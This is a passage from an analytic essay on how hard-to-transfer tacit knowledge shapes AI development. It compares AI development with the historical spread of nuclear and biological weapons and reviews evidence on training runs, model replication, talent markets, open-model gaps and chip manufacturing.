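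The models in that test are no longer current, and the human sample was tiny. Collins and Thorne also expected later models to pass once people had discussed the puzzle in print, and they would attribute that success to the discussion rather than to better reasoning. A later success on the same puzzle therefore couldn't count against their view, so a fair test would need new puzzles each time.

In an earlier paper, *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that language models handle language startlingly well, but says that they lack a moral compass because they produce fabrications as fluently as facts. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares such models to writing, print and markets, which also let people access and rearrange what others have made.

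Under another definition, language models can already have tacit knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's account, in which a system has tacit knowledge if it represents rules only implicitly and those rules affect its behaviour. That account doesn't require an apprenticeship or membership of a group. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define the term, and an employer who wants a fast kernel will care more about whether the kernel works than about which definition is used.

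Machines can also learn from the record of what experts did. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 exchanges in which tutors responded to children's mistakes in mathematics, and asked it to describe how the expert tutors thought. They compared the resulting guide with one that earlier researchers had produced by interviewing four experts. Novices who read GPT-4o's guide scored closer to the experts than novices who read the interview-based guide, by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The clearest gain was in how caring their replies were, because GPT-4o's guide made acknowledging a pupil's effort a separate step. GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, so the result may partly reflect how that model scores replies.

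*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of human judgement fits into rules. The researchers collected 317 million judgements of written work, such as votes, prizes and decisions to accept a paper. They tried to predict these judgements with computer programs and written criteria, and compared the results with those of a model trained directly on the texts and the judgements. Programs and criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The shortfall grew with the number of people who took part in a judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge. The researchers don't claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge. But the trained model learned it from examples without anyone stating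 it, which weakens the case that a machine must join a community to learn any of its standards.

### Four engineering skills

Collins's categories fit AI engineering only roughly, and most skills involve more than one. Somatic knowledge matters least because little of the work is physical.

The tacit knowledge used in tuning a kernel is mostly relational. An engineer learns how a particular chip behaves and which tricks make it faster, and could write most of this down given time and a reason to. Success is also easy to check, by confirming that the program gives the right numbers and timing how long it takes. A machine can therefore practise without a teacher, and can make thousands of attempts if chips are available.

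Reading a loss curve is also relational tacit knowledge, but it probably includes something closer to the Glasgow physicist's eye for grease. A person who has seen many curves may recognise a dangerous spike before they can explain what is wrong with it. A company could save its old curves, with notes on what happened next, for people or machines to learn from. Practice at full scale is harder to get, because the largest runs are few and smaller ones can mislead, as Marin's did.

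Judging a result takes both relational and collective tacit knowledge. A team can add a known trap to a checklist, such as test questions that have leaked into the training data. It is much harder to write rules for when a surprising result is convincing, or for which of ten promising results deserves a month of work, because the answer depends on standards that researchers share and keep revising. Researchers can also face the experimenter's regress. If a new test suggests that a model has an unexpected ability, the model may have it or the test may be faulty, and there may be no trusted test to settle which. A machine can learn from past human verdicts, but it will also learn the mistakes in them.

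A directory can't fully capture the skill of knowing whom to ask, though this looks like the easiest of the four to write down. It can list who in a company has worked on what, but it can't make anyone answer, or answer candidly. Collins traced twelve links between laser laboratories, and eleven grew out of earlier dealings or personal acquaintance, in one case because a scientist had been best man at a wedding. The twelfth began with a letter and was fragile at first. This part of the skill is collective, because it depends on friendships, reputations and an unspoken sense of who owes whom a favour. An AI system that can work out the answer for itself might never need to learn whom to ask.

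## Did scarce know-how slow nuclear and biological weapons?

Physicists who lacked the skill to copy a laser lost some months of work. If nuclear weapons depend on the same kind of skill, its slow spread may have affected which countries obtained them, and when. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi investigated this in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They used the historical record to study the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and the countries that followed. Their account of how designers worked in the late 1980s comes mostly from their own interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The interviews covered only unclassified matters.

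### Los Alamos

By early 1943, physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well enough to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the bomb laboratory because he thought that once the nuclear material had been produced, putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious". Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan had room for 43 people, including five secretaries.

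Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much came from practical jobs the physicists had taken for granted. They had expected to buy one major component from the military, but nothing available met their needs, and they had to develop most of it themselves. To study the first tiny samples of plutonium, the laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists used to handling very small specimens. In 1944, the team found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from those samples, so it had to abandon one of its designs. Colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning.

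The replacement design required the physicists to work in a field they knew less well. Their early work on it "suffered from being too formal and mathematical", and they gained much of the intuition they lacked by talking with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist.

Building a bomb clearly took more than nuclear physics. Some of what was missing was explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, and some was a fact about plutonium that nobody had yet discovered, so we can't infer from this alone that tacit knowledge was missing too. MacKenzie and Spinardi think it was, but they call this conclusion tentative because the historians they relied on had been asking other questions.

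### What the designers said

Forty years later, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. In the interviews, they said that even the best programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of a test explosion came within 25% of it.

They made up the difference with what they called judgement, which included a sense of which parts of a program to trust and whether an ageing component would matter. One designer had tried to put all this into a classified textbook and failed, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Younger designers learned it by working beside senior ones, who also reviewed their proposals, sometimes harshly enough to make them cry. The interviewees said a trained physicist took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become a full designer. One estimated that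 the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, while another said about seventy.

Factories depended on this judgement too. Some of the thousands of parts in a weapon inevitably got nicked or scratched, and testing or replacing each damaged one would have been too expensive. So the factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which blemishes mattered. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

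The designers had a motive to emphasise judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and if people can learn judgement only through testing, that is a good argument for more tests. However, the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered. The laboratories' computer specialists didn't claim that their programs were sufficient, though they might have gained from doing so.

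A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, which designers had made so compact that small changes could ruin them. Simpler weapons tolerate more error, so a country building its first one might need less judgement, but we can't tell from the interviews how much less.

### Countries that came later

If tacit knowledge matters, a country with stolen plans should still have to work out a lot for itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology allows a rough comparison.

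| Country | Start of programme | First test | Help from earlier weapon designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Stolen documents, but no contact |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Over twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Papers left behind by Soviet advisers |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on it at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, decided that copying it would be safer than using a Soviet design. When he named 70 people he wanted, someone asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that the stolen information had done little to reduce the experimental work, since his staff had to repeat all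 the calculations and experiments. National pride may have given him reason to say so, but the project still took four years, which supports him to some extent. The documents did help by showing which approaches were worth pursuing.

Britain had both documents and experienced people. Its Los Alamos veterans, including Fuchs, wrote a working manual from memory, hoping it would save them from repeating the American laboratory's work, but it largely didn't. They knew what the finished components should be like but often not how to make them, and none of them had worked in every part of the laboratory. In 1944, officials planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952, the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

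Personal contact alone doesn't explain the differences in speed in the table. Britain had the most contact, but took longer than the Soviet Union and as long as France. Stalin gave his project very high priority, whereas British officials had to compete for skilled staff and had less money. Every country in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, which was usually a much bigger job than the design work. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore don't estimate how many years any country lost for lack of know-how.

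Livermore comes closer to isolating the effect of know-how. It opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and the American stock of nuclear material, but few of its staff had designed a weapon and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and one left the tower that had held the device still standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so the failures may reflect a risky design as well as inexperience.

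The first nuclear tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which is evidence against the importance of local skill. But those countries had spent so much on nuclear material that they had strong reasons to prepare thoroughly, so we can infer little from their success about how hard that preparation was.

Countries could later buy some of what Los Alamos had to invent, including fast computers and precision machinery. Iraq bought much of this and searched the published literature thoroughly. Its programme began in the mid-1970s but had produced no bomb by 1991, when inspectors arrived after the Gulf War and identified a shortage of skilled people as its main weakness. Skill wasn't the only problem, since Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a proven bomb design, but one official reportedly remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't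 mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Pakistan still took several years to master part of the technology.

### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that humanity could lose some of the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons, although many defence experts believe the bomb can't be uninvented. Barring a catastrophe, explicit knowledge such as published physics will survive in libraries. Tacit knowledge is skill, which fades without practice and dies out if nobody teaches it. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, this tacit knowledge might disappear. Engineers could still build a bomb afterwards, but they would have to reinvent it instead of copying it from the surviving documents.

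Some archaeologists believe they have similarly recovered the lost skill of shaping flint into tools, though nobody can be sure they do it the way people did in the Stone Age.

Reinventing nuclear weapons would take time and a large staff, and other countries might notice before it succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a system down and may make it more stable. They don't claim that forgetting how to build the weapons would be enough. Governments would also have to control nuclear material and persuade one another that they were safer without the weapons.

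They give three reasons for caution. People would still know that a bomb is possible, which saves much doubt and wasted effort. Some of the skills also exist in other industries, particularly nuclear power. And a group content with a crude weapon might not need the elaborate programmes governments have built. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could succeed if it obtained the material. He later put his name to a less alarming assessment that gave more weight to experience.

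An American experiment in the 1960s gives the sceptics some support. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons to design one from public sources. They produced a credible design on paper. But Livermore didn't ask them to build it, and most of the difficulty at Los Alamos and in the later programmes was in turning a design into a weapon.

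A later article, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), treats losing weapons know-how as only one part of lasting disarmament, which would mean taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs. On that view, a country that lost its designers but kept its factories and its reasons for wanting a bomb would be only partly disarmed.

### Slowed or stopped?

The historian Michael Dennis reviewed much the same evidence in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for the CIA's journal in 2013. He called a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The delay gives other governments time for diplomacy or economic pressure, if they know the programme exists.

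The barrier also falls as manufacturers build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories later bought a machine for the job and trained people to use it.

By 1995, eight countries had followed the United States in building nuclear weapons or acquiring the ability to, and North Korea has since joined them. The claim that every determined country succeeds is hard to disprove, because people often judge a country's determination by whether it kept going until it had a bomb. Libya spent heavily and arranged to buy a complete system from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003.

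A shortage of skill can delay a weapons project long enough for something else to stop it. Iraq might well have built a bomb eventually, but losing a war over Kuwait ended the project first. If nobody had intervened, the shortage would only have postponed the bomb, and it did nothing to ensure that anyone would intervene.

Seeing the work up close did not always lead experts to slow it, either. Some Manhattan Project scientists tried to influence how their government used the bomb, but Fuchs used his access to help the Soviet Union build one.

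### Biological weapons

A government can guard nuclear material, which is rare and hard to produce. Living organisms can reproduce, so scarce material is a weaker obstacle to a biological weapon, and scarce skill may matter more. Organisms are also sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied state and terrorist programmes for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She found that they were slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, even when well funded. She attributes much of this to how the programmes were run. Secret programmes divided specialists into groups that couldn't freely discuss their work, and political interference disrupted teams that needed to work together for years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts at biological attacks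 failed.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, reached similar conclusions from interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists. When the Soviet programme moved established work to a new site, the staff needed years to get it going, even with written procedures and experienced colleagues. Part of the skill belonged to a team in a particular place, so a document or a single recruit could transfer only some of it.

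This evidence comes from a small number of secret programmes, and former participants may misremember or exaggerate the difficulties. The Soviet Union did eventually produce biological weapons, so here too a shortage of skill slowed a well-funded state but did not stop it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the know-how barrier remains. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, warning that inexperience is a poor defence because some misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Olvera disagrees in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, which involves muscle memory and the senses as well as words. Researchers could test these views by putting beginners in a laboratory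 and seeing whether AI can replace the mentor.

### Trials with novices

Early studies tested only planning. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes an OpenAI study in which 100 people worked on questions about biological threats. Access to GPT-4 improved their accuracy slightly at most, and the difference could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND likewise found no significant difference between attack plans teams prepared with and without a language model.

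The largest trial of practical work took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without a teacher on five tasks that together imitated the steps of making a virus. The staff who scored the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

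Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all the participants. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a moderate disadvantage) to 2.62 times (a substantial advantage).

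The main result is weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further, with a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Other results bear more directly on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helps. But 55% of the internet group learned to grow healthy cells, so the lack of a mentor was evidently less of an obstacle to that task than researchers had expected.

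Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a task that began with choosing which materials to combine and how, a decision participants could make at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had also ordered wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people had a workable plan on their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

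Bad advice, and not just a lack of practical skill, seems to explain much of the low success rate. Only 12 of 56 participants succeeded overall, but among the 29 who found the right plan, the rate was 12 out of 29, or 41%. Those 29 may also have been more capable to begin with, so correct advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. A larger benefit is therefore plausible today, but only a new trial could show whether beginners can turn the better advice into better laboratory work.

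AI made a much larger difference when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice.

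The study appeared in February 2026, so it used no models newer than that. The laboratory trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025, although GPT-5 arrived partway through. Both studies therefore describe AI well behind the best available in December 2026.

### What carries over to AI

People who understand a theory can badly underestimate the engineering it requires, as Wigner and Oppenheimer did, and AI researchers could plausibly make the same mistake. Rivals also gain from seeing that something works, even if they don't learn how. Britain's first test in 1952 helped persuade the French government that a bomb was within reach, and a successful AI model can encourage a competitor in the same way.

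Software is much easier to copy than a weapon. Fuchs's documents described a bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed factories and years of work to make one. A thief who copied the files of a trained AI model would have the model itself, including abilities that its developers couldn't explain. The thief would still need chips and some engineers to run it. Building a better model would require more of the original team's know-how, unless the stolen model could do that work.

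Experiments on software are also usually faster and cheaper. Weapon designers had few tests to learn from, and each explosion destroyed the instruments closest to it. The novices in Cambridge had to wait for cells to grow. A programmer can often change a program, run it and measure the result within minutes. The largest training runs are slow and rare, so they resemble nuclear tests more than ordinary programming.

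Scientists' experience fits this difference. Researchers already use AI a great deal, but it helps them less with laboratory experiments, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, which reports on a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Most AI engineering happens on computers, so the laboratory trial probably understates how far AI can make up for missing skill in AI engineering.

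The uninvention argument is weaker for AI too. If AI companies stopped work for two generations, their engineers' skills would fade much as weapon designers' would. But a stored AI model that could write kernels could still write them when someone switched it back on, whereas nobody could learn to design a bomb from a stored one.

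## How much of AI development depends on know-how that is hard to pass on

Much of the work of building a large AI model never appears in a research paper. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had worked on large language models at frontier companies or on leading open models. One said that a lot of the job was dealing with faults in big computing clusters, which a typical paper would leave out. Another described reverse-engineering chip designs to write faster code for them.

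Of the eight people Owen interviewed, those who worked on small experiments hardly mentioned running them as a separate task, but those who worked at large scale found it a serious challenge. If that is typical, a student with a few chips can't practise some of the skills a frontier developer needs. The sample is small, though, and the interviews don't show how long any of these skills takes to learn, because Owen mainly wanted to know what AI might automate.

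### Kernels and clusters

A chip can do arithmetic faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. So a kernel programmer loads the numbers in blocks that fit into a small, fast memory near the arithmetic units, and does as much as possible with each block before fetching the next. The best size and order of the blocks change with each new chip and depend on details that its manufacturer may not publish.

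Few people are very good at this, but a developer doesn't always need one of them, since anyone with the same chip can reuse a good kernel. The Marin team wrote none for its 32-billion-parameter model. As Google Open Source Blog explains, the team relied on a compiler, a program that turns ordinary code into instructions for the chip, and the chips' efficiency held steady. (Google makes both the compiler and the chips, so it had a reason to publicise this.)

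Engineers can spread a training run over thousands of chips by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and different text to learn from, splitting each large calculation between neighbouring chips, or putting successive layers of the model on different chips. Big runs combine these methods. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and time spent waiting for other chips wastes money. Because a poor arrangement may still produce a model, though late and at great expense, it takes experience to know how much faster the run could have gone.

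One measure of this skill is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a run achieves. Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that each chip performed up to 147 trillion operations a second, about 47% of the maximum. EleutherAI, an independent collective that paid nothing for its computing, reached 117 trillion on the same type of chip, or about 37%. Its model was easier to divide among chips because it had only 20 billion parameters, compared with OPT's 175 billion. Even so, EleutherAI came fairly close to the efficiency of Meta, one of the world's richest companies, with two people doing most of the work.

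### Keeping a run alive

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips between November 2021 and January 2022. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, it announced that it was releasing all its notes on the process, which large companies rarely do. The notes include a 114-page logbook by the engineers on call. Lockwood's *OPT-175B* estimates that the training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

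Broken hardware caused much of the trouble. Over two months, the engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and took more than 100 machines out of service. Each time, they paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones, and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

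The loss also diverged, meaning it shot up and didn't come back down. The engineers found they could usually rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. They had planned for the learning rate to rise briefly and then fall smoothly, but they ended up changing it repeatedly. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but the model soon stopped improving with it, so they switched back.

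Choosing which checkpoint to restart from took judgement, because one that was too recent already contained the problem. The engineers noticed that training tended to diverge when the numbers in the model's final layer suddenly grew and the scaling factor that keeps very small values from being rounded to zero collapsed. They began to restart from checkpoints where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and the numbers in the final layer would go on to shrink. The paper describes this rule, so engineers who weren't there can use it.

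Programmers have since built much of this work into software. During 54 days of training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected failures, roughly one every three hours, and automatic systems handled about 99% of them. Loss spikes are also better understood. By early 2026, the company Arcee had trained Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, without any loss spikes.

The Marin run of 2025 gives reason to doubt that the problem has gone away. The team saw that the size of the updates always jumped before a loss spike, but still didn't know how to prevent the spikes. QK-Norm eventually stopped them, but the underlying cause remained unclear. The makers of Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm, so better settings might also have worked. Some of the reassurance about the spikes came privately from people the Marin team trusted, so a team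 without such contacts would have had less advice to consider.

Chan and colleagues write that monitoring a large training run can involve "heuristics and on-the-fly interventions", citing Marin, an open project. Frontier developers rarely publish their logs, so the public evidence on this skill comes from a few unusually open projects with less experience than the leading companies. This evidence may make the work look more improvised than it is at the frontier. But frontier runs are larger, and their engineers meet some problems before anyone else does.

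### Choosing data and predicting what will scale

A recipe for training data, which lists the sources, the share of each and the filters, would fit on a page, but developers mostly keep it secret. Such a secret is the simplest kind of relational tacit knowledge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

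Working out the recipe is harder than copying it. The OPT team left out parts of a public collection of text after tests on a small model suggested that they made training less stable. Marin published its mixture in full, but still ran into a fault in how it shuffled the data. To decide which item came next, the software used the rule

p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

where N is the number of items, and a and b are fixed numbers. If a and N have no common factor, the rule picks every item exactly once, and it needs almost no memory. But it moves through the collection in equal steps, and with an unlucky step size it can serve up a long stretch of similar documents. Near step 190,000, the loss on the training data shifted and stayed there, although the team hadn't changed the mixture and the loss on separate test text was unaffected. The engineers had already begun to suspect the shuffle. They replaced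 it with one that mixes more thoroughly, and the shift disappeared.

Developers also have to decide which small-scale results to trust, because testing every idea on a full-sized model would be too expensive. They often train a series of small models, plot the loss against the amount of computing used, and extend the curve. The curve can predict the loss quite well and still miss other problems, such as the unexpected instability in Marin. One of Owen's interviewees also pointed out that some methods that work at very large scale have never worked on small models, so a cautious team would wrongly reject them.

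Researchers are making part of this skill explicit. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how, in spring 2026, Marin announced the loss it expected from a 129-billion-parameter model before training it. The forecast was 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. A forecast is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, but one run can't show how often the method works. Forecasting the loss also gives researchers little help in choosing which new ideas to include in the next big run.

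### Who reproduced GPT-3

If know-how were the main obstacle to building large models, developers with enough chips should still have struggled to match GPT-3. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Cottier (2022) had found twelve other models roughly as capable as GPT-3 by September 2022. DeepMind finished the first of them, Gopher, about seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. OPT-175B, the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, came out 23 months after GPT-3.

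Most of those 23 months passed before work on OPT began. Cottier estimates that the project lasted 78 days, including 33 days of training, and that its core team had eleven people. Google also had the resources to build such a model earlier than it did, and Cottier thinks it was slow mainly because its researchers had less faith in making models bigger. DeepMind had begun scaling up its own models before GPT-3 appeared.

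Cottier concluded that the biggest obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people who could overcome the practical problems of training. He was fairly confident that no university, very small company or independent group had replicated GPT-3 on its own. EleutherAI came closest, and it depended on chips that CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent it for free in order to test them.

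Cottier also worked out roughly how far money could make up for a lack of skill. At 2022 list prices, the computing for GPT-3 would have cost about $0.8 million if the chips had run at their full theoretical speed and the team had got everything right first time. A real project's computing budget is about

$0.8 million × K × D ÷ U

where K is the project's total computing divided by the computing for the final run, D is the fraction of the list price the team pays, and U is the fraction of full speed it achieves. Cottier suggested values for a leading laboratory and for four people with two years' relevant experience between them.

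| | Leading laboratory | Four less experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing compared with the final run (K) | 2 times | 5 times |
| Fraction of list price (D) | 30% | 63% |
| Fraction of full speed (U) | 50% | 30% |
| Computing budget | about $1 million | about $8.6 million |

The less experienced team pays nearly nine times as much for the same model. But some of the difference has little to do with skill, because the laboratory gets cheaper computing by owning its chips. If both teams paid the same price for computing, the less experienced team would spend about four times as much. Cottier warns that the cost model is crude and that a team's efficiency doesn't rise in a simple way with its experience.

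The calculation suggests that in 2022 a rich but inexperienced developer could have made up for much of its lack of skill by spending more. This gets harder as models grow. A large company can tolerate wasting three-quarters of a $4 million budget, but wasting the same share of $4 billion might end the project, and there may not be enough chips available to make up for the waste.

Free software lowered the barrier further. OpenAI didn't release the programs it used to train GPT-3, so other researchers, including a team at the chip company Nvidia, had to work out equivalents. Developers then used Nvidia's version, Megatron-LM, to build OPT-175B, EleutherAI's model and several others. A graduate student who had copied the earlier GPT-2 said that a high-school student could do it with Megatron and enough money. Sid Black, who did most of the work on EleutherAI's model, found the tools frustrating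 and slow to adapt, but was glad to have them.

Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. A leading developer builds something that nobody else fully understands, others publish pieces of the answer, and each piece makes the next attempt easier. The first few teams to follow therefore need a lot more skill than later ones. The scarcity that premise 2 describes is real but temporary for any particular model. Expertise stays scarce overall only if leading developers keep moving on to problems that have no published solutions.

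### Pay, poaching and travel

Employers have behaved as though the best researchers are extremely scarce. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that such offers were for a small number of senior roles. Earlier that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away confidential information.

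High pay is weaker evidence of scarce know-how than it looks. If a company spends $10 billion on computing, a researcher who makes it 2% more efficient saves $200 million, and may be worth an enormous salary even if a hundred other people could do nearly as well. The company may also be paying for secrets. A recruit who remembers which experiments failed at a rival can save months of work. That knowledge would be easy to write down, but the rival would have legal objections to anyone doing so.

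Cottier points out that a shortage of skill can hold a project back even when salaries are a small part of its costs, because training enough people takes time. Until more engineers are trained, offering more money only moves experienced ones from one company to another, which slows the first and speeds up the second. So a shortage could hurt every employer and still have a modest effect on the field as a whole. Poaching also spreads know-how, because people take it with them when they move, as Collins observed among the builders of the TEA laser.

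### Three months behind

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, seems a convenient measure of how fast know-how spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated this gap for 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open releases were between two and six months behind when they appeared, so the gap has been short for some time.

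Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not.

Whichever figure is right, it measures more than skill. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. By December it had grown to 93 because no better open model had come out in the next 29 days, though Moonshot had lost no know-how. Raschka also notes that companies may have had equally good models in private before releasing them, which would make the true gap longer.

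Computing power also affects the gap, since a team with fewer chips will usually finish later even if its engineers are just as good. Published research narrows the gap because a team that reads about a successful method doesn't have to discover it. Some developers also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This may greatly reduce their need for the people who built the original model.

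Distillation may explain much of the catching up. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, extracted billions of tokens from American models. The agencies call the practice the core of those companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But the accusers have commercial or national reasons to play down Chinese engineering, and a team still needs considerable skill to turn another model's answers into a leading model.

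American and Chinese AI developers build on each other's models, which makes it hard to say whose know-how a given model reflects. For example, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on top of Chinese open models.

A three-month gap could therefore mean a large difference in know-how, mostly masked by distillation, or a very small one, exaggerated by a chip shortage. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest asking what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers would slow down as well if they depend heavily on American models, but would catch up if they depend mainly on their own engineers, data and chips.

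A better test of know-how would give two teams the same chips, data and publications and compare what they built. Nobody has run that experiment at the frontier, but comparing Marin's 32-billion-parameter model with Olmo 3, a model of the same size from a much larger team, is a rough approximation. The two models tied on Marin's own set of tests, though Olmo 3 was clearly better at mathematics and coding. This suggests that one full-time engineer and some part-time advisers, using good public tools, could get respectable results at a scale others had already explored. It is weaker evidence of how many people are able to work at a scale nobody has explored.

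### Making the chips

Know-how may be hardest to pass on in the factories that make AI chips. Making a chip takes thousands of physical steps, and a small error in one of them can ruin it. Even a company that already has the know-how finds it hard to move to a new site. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had the designs, equipment and money when it built a factory in Arizona. But in 2023 it postponed the start of production there, saying it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install the machines, a claim local unions disputed. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train workers there, and the factory was producing advanced chips by early 2025.

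The hardest machine to copy is probably the one that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on the silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells it. The machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning each one into a hot gas that gives off the light. Extremely smooth mirrors then direct the light onto the silicon. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but chips made with the technology didn't go on sale in quantity until about 2019.

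The United States and the Netherlands have kept ASML from selling these machines to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

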